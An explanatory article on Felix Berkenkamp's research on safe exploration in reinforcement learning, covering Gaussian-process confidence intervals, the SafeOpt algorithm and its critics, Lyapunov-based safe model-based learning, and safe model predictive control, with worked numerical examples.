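# Felix Berkenkamp's research on safe exploration in reinforcement learning

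## Who is Felix Berkenkamp, and what is safe exploration?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns to control a system by trying actions and collecting rewards for good results. The program starts without a model of the system, so it has to find out what each action does. Most algorithms do this by choosing actions partly at random. Given enough time, they will have tried everything and can settle on what worked best. Bad trials do no harm in a simulator, but a real robot may fly into a wall and be too damaged to continue learning.

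Felix Berkenkamp, a German machine learning researcher at the engineering company Bosch, has worked on safe exploration since he was a student. Safe exploration means gathering data about an unknown system without breaking a stated safety condition at any point during learning. His doctoral thesis, *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), gives the example of a flying robot that must not hit obstacles. At first the robot should only hover. Once it has gathered data from hovering, it can fly slowly enough to always stop in time when it detects an obstacle. It should fly fast only after it has learned about its surroundings.

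No algorithm can explore safely without assuming something about the system, because its very first command may cause a crash. Berkenkamp therefore requires a way of controlling the robot, however poor, that is already known to be safe from its initial state. For a car that should get round a track quickly, standing still would do. This may seem to assume too much, and he makes a similar criticism of methods that assume a human supervisor or a known backup plan in every state. His defense is that the starting behavior is safe only in a small region, while the best safe behavior usually lies outside it, so the algorithm still has to collect the evidence that leads there. Sometimes that means studying maneuvers that are clearly not the best, such as how to get back to where it started. Ordinary exploration doesn't require this, so its performance guarantees do not carry over to the safe case.

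### Career

Berkenkamp took a master's degree in mechanical engineering at ETH Zurich and stayed for a doctorate, which he completed in 2019 under the computer scientist Andreas Krause. His other adviser was Angela Schoellig, a roboticist then at the University of Toronto and now at the Technical University of Munich. He then went into industry. His staff page at the Bosch Center for AI lists him as a research scientist interested in using uncertainty to make better decisions, both to use less data and to stay safe while learning.

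Berkenkamp was still discussing this problem in February 2024, when he gave a talk titled *Towards real-world RL* to researchers who apply reinforcement learning to particle accelerators. One slide reads, "Random actuation not great for real systems" (Berkenkamp, 2024). Another summarizes the state of the art as building a simulator, training under randomly varied conditions, and hoping for the best.

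His recent papers cover a wider range of topics. A publication list titled *Felix Berkenkamp* includes at least 35 papers from 2015 to 2025. The newest, *Uncertainty Representations in State-Space Layers for Deep Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Luis, Bottero and colleagues, 2024), appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025 and gives his affiliation as Bosch Corporate Research. It studies programs that must act without fully observing the state of a system, such as a chatbot deciding whether it knows a user's taste well enough to recommend a restaurant. The paper again concerns uncertainty, but the program's goal is reward, with no safety condition. Patent Leaderboard's *Felix Berkenkamp* lists three Bosch patents issued in 2025, including one on learning policies for robots and one on controlling physical or chemical processes.

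### Policies, uncertainty and Gaussian processes

A policy, or controller, is the rule a learning system uses to choose an action in each state. For a quadrotor (a helicopter with four rotors), the state is its position, velocity, tilt and rotation rates, and the policy turns those numbers into flight commands.

The designer of such a machine faces two kinds of uncertainty. One comes from things that vary from run to run, such as gusts of wind, and no amount of data will remove it. The other, called epistemic uncertainty, comes from lack of data and shrinks as data arrive. For example, how strongly the rotors respond to a command is fixed, but nobody has measured it yet. Berkenkamp's methods depend on keeping track of epistemic uncertainty.

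The usual tool is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts an unknown function and attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. It treats the function's values at any finite set of inputs as jointly normally distributed. A function called the kernel determines how strongly the values at two inputs are correlated. With the squared-exponential kernel, a common choice, nearby inputs have nearly the same value, and the correlation falls toward zero as inputs get farther apart.

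A small invented example shows the model at work. Let the unknown function be the clearance, in meters, that a quadrotor keeps from a wall under a given controller setting, with anything below zero meaning a collision. Before any data the model predicts 0 for every setting, with a standard deviation of 1. Each measured clearance carries noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The confidence interval is the prediction plus or minus β times its standard deviation; take β = 2 for now. A pilot flies setting A *n* times and the readings average 1.5. For any setting whose kernel value with A is *k*, the general formulas in the thesis reduce to

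prediction = 1.5 × *k* × *n* / (*n* + 0.25)

variance = 1 − *k*² × *n* / (*n* + 0.25)

and the intervals come out as follows.

| Setting | Kernel value with A | No flights | One flight at A | Four flights at A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −2.00 to 2.00 | 0.31 to 2.09 | 0.93 to 1.90 |
| B | 0.9 | −2.00 to 2.00 | −0.11 to 2.27 | 0.30 to 2.25 |
| C | 0.3 | −2.00 to 2.00 | −1.57 to 2.29 | −1.49 to 2.34 |

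After one flight at setting A, the whole interval for A is above zero, but a flight at B, a close neighbor, might still collide. After four flights at A, the interval for B is also above zero, so B can be tested even though nobody has flown it. Further flights at A can never reduce the variance for setting C by more than 9 percent, so evidence about C has to come from B or from settings beyond it. Before any flights, not even A counts as safe, so the safe starting point has to come from outside the model.

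All of Berkenkamp's safe exploration methods act only where the confidence interval lies entirely on the safe side. The area they can treat as safe grows as data narrow the intervals.

### What makes an interval trustworthy

An interval that is too narrow could certify a crash. Berkenkamp calls a model well-calibrated if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true function lies inside the intervals at every input and after every measurement, all at once. The "all at once" matters, because an algorithm that runs hundreds of trials has hundreds of chances to be wrong. The factor β has to be large enough to secure this, and the thesis gives a formula for it:

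β = *B* + 4σ √(*I* + 1 + ln(1/δ))

Here σ is the noise level, *I* measures how much information the data carry about the function, and *B* is an upper bound on the function's RKHS norm. A reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) is the family of functions one can build by adding weighted copies of a kernel. The norm measures how irregular a function is relative to that kernel. In the quadrotor example, a function equal to 1 at both settings A and B can have a norm as low as 1.03. A function that drops from 1 at A to −1 at B needs a norm of at least 4.47, because the kernel treats the two settings as very similar. A bound of 2 therefore rules out the drop.

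With *B* = 2 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives a β of about 6.7 after the four flights, compared with 2 in the table. The interval for A then runs from −0.20 to 3.03, so A no longer passes. The proof can therefore require a far more conservative β than the usual two standard deviations. This β also depends on *B*, a property of the unknown function, so the designer has to set *B* from prior knowledge or guess.

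Some of the proofs also use a Lipschitz constant, an upper bound on how fast a function can change. If clearance changes by at most 2 meters per unit of the setting, and clearance is 1 meter at a setting of 3, then no setting between 2.5 and 3.5 can cause a collision. A bound on the RKHS norm implies a Lipschitz bound with respect to the distance that the kernel defines between settings.

The kernel is an assumption too. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) illustrate the danger in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* with a car on bumpy terrain, where a stretch of the road has no measurements. When they tuned the kernel's parameters to the data, the Gaussian process became less certain over the gap, as it should, but with the wrong parameters its predictions were inaccurate and overconfident. This error is especially dangerous in safe exploration because the test of whether an action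 is safe relies on the same model and will not detect it.

### An early trial on a quadrotor

Berkenkamp and Schoellig tried the principle in simulation in a 2014 workshop paper, *Learning-based Robust Control*. Berkenkamp's first full conference paper, *Safe and Robust Learning Control with Gaussian Processes*, also written with Schoellig, tested it in flight experiments on a real machine and appeared at the European Control Conference in 2015.

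Berkenkamp and Schoellig started from robust control, a field that dates from the 1980s. A robust controller keeps a system stable for every model within a stated range of uncertainty. Engineers traditionally fix that range before operation, so the controller never becomes less conservative, however long the machine runs. Berkenkamp and Schoellig used a Gaussian process to narrow the range as data came in.

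Their method splits the machine's motion into a part that the engineer knows and a remainder that the Gaussian process learns. It approximates the motion near one operating point, such as hovering in place, with a linear system. The slope of a Gaussian process is also a Gaussian process, so each coefficient of the linear system has its own confidence interval, which they set at two standard deviations (95 percent). An optimization program then finds the best-performing controller that stabilizes every linear system within those intervals. More data narrows the intervals, so the controller has to stabilize fewer possible systems and can react more sharply.

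They tested the method on a commercial quadrotor, the Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, whose built-in controller they could not inspect, and gave the method no prior model of how it flies. They recorded data 80 times a second while someone flew the quadrotor by hand, and computed controllers from the first 800, 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 samples. Each controller then had to move the quadrotor one meter sideways in two directions at once. The error fell with every increase in data, and after 3,000 samples, or 37.5 seconds of flight, the quadrotor tracked its target closely. The first 800 samples happened to contain more motion in one direction than in the other, and the first controller performed better in that direction. The gap closed as data on the other direction came in. The controller was cautious where data were missing, as it should be under the principle.

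The guarantee is modest and holds only near the operating point. Berkenkamp and Schoellig concede that cutting the intervals off at two standard deviations "may lead to problems in very rare cases." If no controller can handle the whole range of uncertainty, the method falls back on one that covers only part of it. A human pilot supplied the data and the algorithm did not decide what to try next, so this was safe learning but hardly exploration yet.

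### Two routes in the thesis

The thesis hands that decision to the algorithm, in two different settings.

In direct policy optimization, the engineer fixes the form of the controller and the algorithm adjusts a few numbers in it. The Gaussian process predicts how a whole trial will turn out for given numbers, much as in the clearance example, and the method doesn't model how the robot moves from one moment to the next. The controller can be almost anything, even one that includes vision or planning software. Berkenkamp's main tool here is an extension of SafeOpt, an algorithm that tries only settings it can certify as safe.

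In model-based reinforcement learning, the Gaussian process predicts which state follows from a given state and action. This lets researchers check, before the robot moves, whether a policy would bring it back to safety from its current state. But it also makes safety harder to establish, because the model is least accurate at the start of learning and the check depends on a long chain of future states rather than the result of one trial. Berkenkamp and his colleagues addressed this problem in a 2017 NeurIPS paper using Lyapunov functions, energy-like quantities that decrease at every step as a system returns to its target.

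## How can a robot's controller be tuned without a dangerous trial?

Most robot controllers contain a few numbers that an engineer has to set, such as how hard to correct an error in position. A model of the robot gives a first guess, which engineers then usually adjust by hand on the real machine. Bayesian optimization automates this adjustment. It usually fits a Gaussian process to the results of past trials and uses that fit to choose the next one, in order to find a good setting in few trials.

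A common rule is to try the setting with the highest upper confidence bound, which is the most optimistic estimate of performance consistent with the data. That bound is high near settings that did well in earlier trials, but also in untested regions. The rule therefore tends to jump far from the settings already tested, and Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) point out in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* that it often picks unstable controllers early on.

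SafeOpt avoids those jumps. Yanan Sui, Alkis Gotovos, Joel Burdick and Andreas Krause presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2015. Berkenkamp applied the algorithm to robots and extended it.

### One round of SafeOpt

The user supplies a list of candidate settings, a threshold that performance must not fall below, and at least one safe starting setting. Suppose the threshold is 0 and performance changes by at most 2 per unit of the setting (a Lipschitz constant of 2). After some trials at a setting of 3.0, the model predicts a performance of 1.0 there, with a standard deviation of 0.2.

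SafeOpt first works out which settings are safe. With β = 2, the interval at 3.0 runs from 0.6 to 1.4. Even if the true value is only 0.6, performance can't reach 0 within a distance of 0.3, so SafeOpt counts every setting from 2.7 to 3.3 as safe.

Among the safe settings, the algorithm looks for possible maximizers, settings that could still be the best. Performance at 3.0 is at least 0.6, so the algorithm excludes a setting whose upper bound is 0.5. It also looks for possible expanders, settings where a good result could certify new ones as safe. If performance at 3.0 turned out to be 1.4, every setting within 0.7 of 3.0 would be certified, which makes 3.0 an expander.

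SafeOpt then tries the maximizer or expander with the widest confidence interval. For example, this might be 3.3, at the edge of the safe region, with an interval from 0.2 to 1.6. If the trial raises the lower bound there to 0.5, settings up to 3.55 become safe, and the next round begins. Settings at the edge usually have the widest intervals, so the safe region keeps growing while the algorithm also learns where performance is best. It can stop once every remaining interval is narrow enough, and it recommends the setting with the highest lower bound.

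The result depends heavily on β. With β = 6, the lower bound at 3.0 is −0.2, so the trials there cannot certify any setting as safe. The algorithm can then use only the settings the user vouched for at the start. A value of 6 is plausible, since the thesis formula gave about 6.7 in the earlier example with four flights.

### What the theorem promises

Sui and colleagues proved that, with a probability the user chooses, SafeOpt never tries a setting that performs below the threshold and eventually comes within a chosen tolerance of the best setting it can safely reach. The proof assumes a finite list of settings, a correct Lipschitz constant, limited noise, and a large enough β. Making β large enough requires the right kernel and a valid upper bound on the function's RKHS norm, which measures its irregularity.

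SafeOpt only explores settings it can safely reach, so it can't find a better group of settings that lies beyond a stretch of unsafe ones. Dominik Baumann and colleagues designed GoSafe (2021) to find such groups. It can try a setting outside the certified region because it monitors the robot during the trial and switches to a backup controller if the robot approaches an unsafe state. Bhavya Sukhija and colleagues later developed GoSafeOpt, which extends the idea to systems with more dimensions.

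### Thirty flights with a quadrotor

For their robot experiments, Berkenkamp and colleagues dropped the Lipschitz constant, which they regarded as one more number to tune. In their version, a setting counts as safe if the Gaussian process's lower bound there reaches the threshold. To find expanders, the algorithm updates the model as if a trial at a candidate setting had returned the top of its interval, then checks how many new settings would pass. Safety is still guaranteed as long as the intervals are valid.

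They tested it on a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, a type of quadrotor Berkenkamp and Schoellig had used before. The algorithm tuned two gains, which determine how strongly the quadrotor tilts in response to its position error and its velocity. Separate controllers handled the other directions. In each trial the quadrotor had to move one meter and settle within five seconds, and its score combined tracking error with control effort. The algorithm chose from a grid of 10,000 gain combinations, some of which were certain to cause a crash. An ordinary Bayesian optimization algorithm would have started with one of those, because the model's predictions were most uncertain there.

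The starting controller was stable but slow. The safety threshold had to be slightly below its performance, because otherwise even nearby settings could not have qualified as safe. The researchers set β to 2 and chose a kernel under which changing a gain by 0.05 to 0.1 could make a large difference to performance. This kernel was a cautious choice because it prevents measurements at one setting from supporting conclusions about distant ones. However, the search takes more flights when less smoothness is assumed.

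The algorithm first used three flights to test gains very close to the starting ones, then tried gains farther away to enlarge the safe region, and finally tested the most promising area more finely. In 30 flights without human intervention, it never tried a controller below the threshold, and the best one moved the quadrotor quickly and smoothly to its target.

This experiment checked safety only indirectly. The researchers reasoned that an unstable controller would score badly over five seconds, so a decent score probably meant a stable flight. But a controller could score well and still come too close to a wall. Berkenkamp's thesis therefore models each safety condition with its own Gaussian process, and a setting passes only if its lower bounds satisfy all the conditions.

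The thesis also adds contexts, which are known circumstances, such as flight speed, that affect the result but are not chosen by the algorithm. The model takes the context as another input, so flights at low speed provide evidence about slightly higher speeds. The algorithm computes the safe settings for the current context only. Berkenkamp tested the extended method on a quadrotor as well.

Berkenkamp and his colleagues released their code as a Python library, also called SafeOpt. It includes the adapted algorithm, the original by Sui and colleagues, and a version that searches with a swarm of moving points instead of a grid. The swarm version works better with many parameters, since a grid with 100 values for each of four gains would have 100 million entries, but its safety guarantee is only heuristic.

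### Why β = 2 voids the guarantee

The main criticism of SafeOpt concerns the β used in the 30 flights. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) examined how researchers had implemented SafeOpt and its variants. As far as they could tell, every implementation had replaced the β from the theory with a rule of thumb, usually a constant such as 2, 3 or 4. The theoretical values were often so large that the algorithm could not explore at all. But the proof covers only a β that makes the intervals valid, so it does not guarantee safety when β is a constant chosen for convenience.

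To see whether this matters in practice, they generated 100 artificial functions with an RKHS norm of 10. For each function they drew 10,000 noisy data sets and fitted a Gaussian process with the correct kernel. With β = 2, the true function left the confidence interval somewhere in about 27 percent of cases, though the rate varied greatly between functions.

An interval can fail in a place the algorithm never visits, so they also ran the original, Lipschitz-based SafeOpt 10,000 times on each of 100 functions, with 20 trials per run. They fixed β at 2 in some runs and in others calculated it from an assumed bound on the norm, aiming for a failure probability of at most 1 percent. The last row of the table shows LoSBO, their own alternative. Final performance is how far the chosen setting got from the threshold to the true maximum, as a share of that distance.

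| Version | Never started | Runs with an unsafe trial | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound 2.5 (too low) | 3.16% | 0.86% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound 20 (too high) | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

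A user can't rely on the average for β = 2, even though it seems tolerable, because they have one robot with one unknown function and can't tell beforehand whether that function resembles the worst one. With the correct norm, there were no unsafe trials, but nearly a third of runs never started exploring. When the bound was doubled as a precaution, more than two-thirds of runs never started.

These were artificial functions, and Berkenkamp's quadrotor used a different version of the algorithm, so the percentages don't apply to it. But if 4 percent of runs included an unsafe trial, a single run would still have a 96 percent chance of being safe. The 30 safe flights therefore showed that the method can work on a real machine, but they are little evidence of how often it would fail.

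A valid β requires an upper bound on the RKHS norm, and Fiedler and colleagues argue that engineers have no reliable way to find one. Mathematicians can describe the norm in several ways, such as a penalty on rapid oscillation, but engineers cannot use these descriptions to turn what they know about a machine into a number. Calculations from sampled values tend to give lower bounds, but safety requires an upper bound. Engineers also cannot find the right value by trial and error, because the safety condition applies from the first trial. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), a short follow-up for control engineers, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe conclude that nobody can currently ensure the practical safety of an algorithm that relies on such a bound.

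### Three attempts at a repair

Fiedler and colleagues first propose to keep SafeOpt but calculate β properly, with a newer formula that uses the data collected. The table's rows with norm bounds come from this version, called Real-β-SafeOpt. In the earlier example, with four flights at setting A and a norm bound of 2, the formula gives a β of about 5.4 instead of 6.7. The interval for A then runs from 0.10 to 2.72, so A passes, whereas it failed with the older formula. With a norm bound of 4, A would fail again. The newer formula makes the method more usable, but the user still has to know the norm.

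The kernel also has to be right. Fiedler and colleagues tested Real-β-SafeOpt with a kernel whose length scale was four times too long, which suited a much smoother function than the real one. On one function, 943 of 10,000 runs included an unsafe trial.

LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization, removes the Gaussian process from the safety check. It takes the performance measured at one setting and subtracts the largest possible measurement error and the Lipschitz constant times the distance to a new setting. If the result is at or above the threshold, the new setting is safe. With a reading of 1.0, a maximum error of 0.2, a Lipschitz constant of 2 and a threshold of 0, every setting within 0.4 passes. The Gaussian process still chooses which safe setting to try next, but the only harm from a bad model is wasted trials. For the same reason, the user can adjust β during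 the run.

This guarantee holds with certainty, provided the two bounds are correct. A Lipschitz constant is easier to interpret than an RKHS norm because it measures how sensitive performance is to a setting. However, for the experiments, LoSBO's inventors calculated it from the true function and added 10 percent, which is impossible for a robot whose performance function is unknown. Estimating it from trials raises the same difficulty as before, since those trials would already have to be safe. There is also no proof that LoSBO will explore well. Its inventors suspect that it could get stuck in unusual cases, although they never saw this happen.

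In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025), Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues instead estimate the norm from data. After each trial, their algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that fit the measurements so far and uses a value near the top of the range of their norms as its bound. With more trials, the random functions resemble the true one more closely and the bound tightens. In a test on 200 artificial functions, the estimate was too low only twice.

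They also estimate the norm separately in small regions around the tested settings, because performance often drops sharply where a controller becomes unstable. If a system multiplies its error by 0.9999 at each step, the error slowly shrinks toward zero, but at 1.0001 it grows without bound. A single norm for the whole range has to account for this drop, so it makes the algorithm overcautious even in distant regions where performance changes gradually. A single Lipschitz constant has the same drawback.

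In simulated tasks, including landing a spacecraft in wind, the method improved performance without an unsafe trial. SafeOpt often failed when its assumed norm was low, and mostly explored too little or stopped early when the norm was high. The researchers also tuned two numbers in a real pendulum's controller in 30 trials, all of them safe.

With the settings Tokmak and colleagues used, their method guarantees a safe run with a probability of only about 89 percent, and that guarantee itself holds with 99 percent confidence. It also assumes that the true function's norm behaves like another draw from the same distribution as the norms of the random functions. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has access to the process that produced the true function, so their choice of random functions amounts to a prior belief about it. Their method therefore replaces a guess about the norm with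 a guess about what kinds of functions are typical.

### Learning more from each trial

In 2019, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause published a method for dealing with unknown model parameters. It gradually shortens the kernel's length scale and raises the norm bound, so that the model allows for increasingly irregular functions and eventually includes the true one. But as Tokmak and colleagues note, the method gives no safety guarantee and doesn't show when the model has come to include the true function. Until it does, the intervals may be wrong.

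He has also tried to reduce the number of real trials. In 2017, he developed a method with Alonso Marco and others for choosing whether to run the next trial in a simulator or on the robot. It weighs the information each would provide against the effort required. On a cart balancing a pole, it found good controllers with fewer physical experiments than ordinary Bayesian optimization. Two later papers with Petru Tighineanu and other colleagues use data from earlier, related tasks. The first compares ways of passing such data to a Gaussian process, and the second builds a model that can handle many earlier tasks at once. A prior based on similar machines is more principled than a guess, but these methods are designed for efficiency and don't guarantee safe trials.

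In 2022, Berkenkamp worked with Alessandro Bottero and others on a method that drops SafeOpt's expanders and tries the safe setting that should reveal most about whether other settings are safe. It doesn't need a grid or a Lipschitz constant. A 2024 extension also searches for the best-performing setting. Both versions still use the Gaussian process to decide what is safe, so, like SafeOpt, they depend on a valid β.

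### SafeOpt in use

SafeOpt has become a standard tool in robotics research. In *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026) reviewed 110 papers on tuning real hardware with Bayesian optimization, and credited Berkenkamp's quadrotor study with introducing safe Bayesian optimization to the field. Researchers have since used SafeOpt and its variants on legged robots, rotating drives and pendulums, and have applied LoSBO's approach to steering cars.

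The criticism has not changed the usual practice much. Stenger and colleagues find that most applications still set β to a constant such as 2 or 3, which they describe as useful caution without a guarantee. Most also fix the kernel's parameters in advance, though it is often unclear how to choose them for an unknown function. One group traced safety violations to a wrong choice. Where a crash only wastes some time, Fiedler and colleagues recommend a different kind of algorithm that allows a few crashes and can explore less cautiously.

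## How can a robot learn how it moves and still be able to recover?

SafeOpt's results apply to only one task, and someone has to return the robot to its starting position before every trial. A robot with a model of its own motion could reuse its data for other tasks and keep learning without a reset. But each action determines where the next one starts, so an action that is harmless in itself can leave the robot in a state it can't recover from. Berkenkamp's usual test case is a pendulum that a motor has to balance upright. If the pendulum leans too far, the motor is too weak to lift it back up.

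In this part of Berkenkamp's work, exploring safely means staying in states from which the robot can still recover. Control theory has had a way to identify such states for more than a century.

### Lyapunov functions and regions of attraction

The region of attraction of a policy is the set of states from which the policy always brings the system back to its target. Checking this directly would require following every possible path forever. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov published a shortcut in 1892. A Lyapunov function *v* gives every state a number, which is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If every step lowers *v*, the system eventually reaches the target. The energy of a mechanical system is often a good choice of *v*.

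The value of *v* only has to decrease at each step inside a level set, which contains all states where *v* is at most some number *c*. A system that starts in this set can't leave it, because *v* would have to rise. The whole level set therefore belongs to the region of attraction, and the engineer looks for the largest *c* at which every state in the set passes the one-step check.

The check requires knowing where each step leads. *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (Berkenkamp, Moriconi and colleagues, 2016) adapts the check to a system whose motion is partly unknown. It keeps the policy and the Lyapunov function *v* fixed and uses a Gaussian process to learn the error in the engineer's model. A state passes if *v* decreases by some margin even at the unfavorable end of the confidence interval. The algorithm measures the motion at the most uncertain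 state in the certified region, updates the model, and computes the region again.

They tried this on a simulated pendulum that could not recover from a lean of more than 30 degrees. The engineer's model ignored friction and put the mass at 100 grams instead of 150. The region calculated from that model alone included states from which the pendulum would have fallen. After 100 measurements, the learned region lay inside the true one. However, the method needs measurements of both the state and its rate of change. It also never improves the policy, so it could be used to learn how far the pendulum can lean and still recover, but not how to recover from a greater lean.

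### The grid test

A year later, in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017), Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues let the policy change during learning. They also switched to discrete time steps, so measuring the state is enough.

*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* assumes that the next state depends only on the current state and action, with no random disturbance, and that the engineer has a rough model of this relationship. The engineer must also supply a Lyapunov function, *v*, and an initial policy that works in some small region around the target. The system, the policy and *v* must all have known Lipschitz constants, and the statistical model must be well-calibrated.

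A computer can't check infinitely many states, so the method checks a grid on which every state lies within a distance τ of some grid point. A grid point *x* passes if

upper bound on *v*(next state) < *v*(*x*) − *L* × τ

where *L* limits how fast the change in *v* over one step can vary from one state to another. The margin *L* × τ covers the states between grid points. If every grid point in a level set passes, the whole level set is a region of attraction, with the probability that the confidence intervals provide.

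To illustrate the test, suppose a cart is at position *x*, its target is 0, and a command *u* should move it to *x* + *u*. The policy *u* = −0.5*x* should halve the distance to the target at every step. Let *v* be that distance. The cart has been tested mostly near the target, so the prediction may be wrong by up to 0.05*x*². If the system and *v* have a Lipschitz constant of 1 and the policy has one of 0.5, the paper's formula gives *L* = 1 × 1 × (0.5 + 1) + 1 = 2.5. With τ = 0.01, the margin *L*τ is 0.025.

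| Position | Predicted next distance | Worst case | Worst case, half the error | Must be below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.0201 | 0.0200 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 3.975 |
| 9 | 4.5 | 8.55 | 6.53 | 8.975 |
| 12 | 6 | 13.2 | 9.6 | 11.975 |

The test passes at distances between about 0.05 and 9.95. If more data halve the model error, the outer limit rises to about 19.95, so the certified region roughly doubles even though the policy hasn't changed.

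The test always fails close to the target, however good the model is, because the margin by which the cart must get closer is larger than the distance it has left. The method has to assume that the initial policy is safe there. A finer grid shrinks this zone. With τ = 0.001 it ends at about 0.005, but the grid has ten times as many points.

### Improving the policy and choosing experiments

As the model improves, more actions pass the test in each state. In the theoretical version of the algorithm, the next policy is the one that passes in the largest possible level set, and it serves as the backup for further experiments.

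An experiment may go uphill as long as it ends in the certified region, where the backup policy can take over. Suppose the cart is at 4, the region extends to 9.95, and the error bound is the same for every command. The algorithm may try *u* = 5, which pushes the cart away from its target to a predicted position of 9. In the worst case the cart ends at 9.8, and the backup policy can still return it to the target. The algorithm rules out *u* = 6 because that command could take the cart to 10.8. Among the permitted experiments, the algorithm chooses the one for which the next value of *v* is most uncertain.

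A robot that returns to its target may still do damage on the way. A car that swings into the opposite lane, for example, might hit something before it comes back. In his thesis, Berkenkamp therefore adds limits on the states a robot may visit. He finds the lowest value of *v* at any forbidden state and keeps the certified region below that value. If the cart had to stay within 6 of its target, the region could extend no farther than that, even though the policy could recover from farther away.

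The main theorem of the 2017 paper gives three guarantees, which hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. First, the certified region always lies inside the true one. Second, no experiment the algorithm chooses takes the system out of the true region. Third, after a finite number of measurements, the algorithm can safely explore at least as much as a hypothetical algorithm that starts from the same safe set and knows the next value of *v* to within a small error ε wherever it can safely go. The number of measurements grows with the size of the grid, and halving ε multiplies it by at least about four.

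"As much as possible" here is relative to the given Lyapunov function, grid and class of policies. The proof of progress also requires a bound on the RKHS norm of the model error, which is as hard to find here as for SafeOpt. It also assumes that the robot can reach whichever state in the region the algorithm picks for measurement.

The theorem also leaves out wind and other disturbances. Constant random pushes keep a robot from ever settling exactly at its target, so it can't be stable in this sense. The thesis allows for such disturbances when learning the model, but its stability result applies to the system without them.

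### Fifty measurements on a pendulum

The theoretical algorithm is impractical because no computer can search through all possible policies for the one with the largest region. The practical version uses gradient descent to look for a policy with a low predicted cost, adding a penalty where the safety test is close to failing. It then computes the region for that policy and can go back to the previous policy if the region has shrunk. The proof that exploration will eventually cover everything reachable does not apply to this version.

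The policy for the simulated pendulum was a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons each. The engineer's model again had too low a mass and no friction, so the controller designed from it used too little force and could recover only from small leans. The pendulum never fell during learning, and after 50 measurements the learned policy had a much larger certified region, which lay inside the true one. The learned policy also brought the pendulum upright far more effectively.

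Berkenkamp and colleagues write that the practical version keeps its safety guarantee, but in the experiment they fixed β at 2, a shortcut that Fiedler and colleagues criticized in SafeOpt. As Berkenkamp's team notes, each state considered individually then passes the safety check with high probability, but this does not hold for all states at once, so the experiment does not test the theorem.

The experiment also needed a Lyapunov function, and the team used the value function, which is the total cost the policy will accumulate from a given state. If every state except the target has a positive cost, this total falls with each step, because the cost just incurred no longer counts. (The paper prints this inequality the wrong way round.) The total is guaranteed to fall only if future costs count in full, but the experiment discounted them. Suppose each step into the future counts 10 percent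 less, the total from the current state is 10, and the current step costs 0.5. The total from the next state is then 9.5 / 0.9, or about 10.6, which is higher. A discounted value function is therefore only a candidate Lyapunov function. The grid test checks for the decrease directly, so a poor candidate leads to a small certified region rather than a false certificate.

The code is available in a Python library, *safe learning*, which also contains the later work on neural-network Lyapunov functions. Its developers tested it on Python 2.7 and 3.5 with an early version of the GPflow package, so rerunning the experiments today would take some work.

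### The reviewers' objections

NIPS published its reviews of *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017) along with the paper. All three reviewers considered the problem important and wanted a harder test than a pendulum, and one recommended rejection.

The most serious practical objection was that computing time could grow exponentially with the number of state variables, because the method relies on a grid of states. One reviewer complained that the authors had brushed this problem aside by saying that policies can be computed offline. The published paper acknowledges this "curse of dimensionality". It says that the robot can safely use any certified policy indefinitely while the computer works on the next one, and that a grid with finer spacing only where necessary would help, but neither removes the problem. The cart example needs about 1,000 grid points.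 A quadrotor's state consists of 12 numbers, and a grid with 1,000 values for each would have 10³⁶ points.

Another reviewer objected that the method treats risk and cost as the same thing, which makes it hard to describe a task whose best states are close to dangerous ones. This is true of the experiment, which used the value function for both, but the theory lets the user choose a Lyapunov function unrelated to the cost. The same reviewer pointed out that many real systems are safe as long as nobody presses a particular button. The theory doesn't cover such systems, because it assumes that small changes in state or action have small effects. Berkenkamp and colleagues argue that safe learning would be impossible without an assumption of this kind.

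The reviewer who recommended rejection noted that a robot can't sample an arbitrary state directly, because it has to travel there, which takes planning over many steps. The paper acknowledges this, and the thesis calls the exploration scheme "idealized".

### Planning the way back

Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2019) added planning in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*. Model predictive control means planning several steps ahead, carrying out only the first, and then planning again. Their robot may leave its known safe region if it has a plan for getting back.

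To check a plan, the algorithm calculates an ellipsoid that contains every state the robot might be in after one step. It feeds this ellipsoid into the model to get a larger one for the following step, and so on. Every ellipsoid must stay within the safety limits, and the last must lie entirely inside the safe region, where a backup controller is available. If the algorithm can't find a new plan at the next step, the robot follows the rest of the old one and then switches to the backup.

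If its confidence intervals are valid, the method keeps the robot safe with high probability for the entire time it operates. Many earlier methods instead limit the risk at each step. If a robot has a 99.9 percent chance of being safe at each step and the steps are independent, its chance of staying safe for 1,000 steps is only about 37 percent.

The team tested different plan lengths on a simulated pendulum by letting the algorithm choose 300 experiments. With one-step plans, it could barely leave the safe region and soon stopped learning anything new. Four-step plans worked best. With five-step plans, the last ellipsoid was often too large to fit into the safe region, so the algorithm became overcautious. Berkenkamp expects longer plans to work better than shorter ones once the model is accurate enough, and suggests lengthening them during learning. These experiments also used β = 2.

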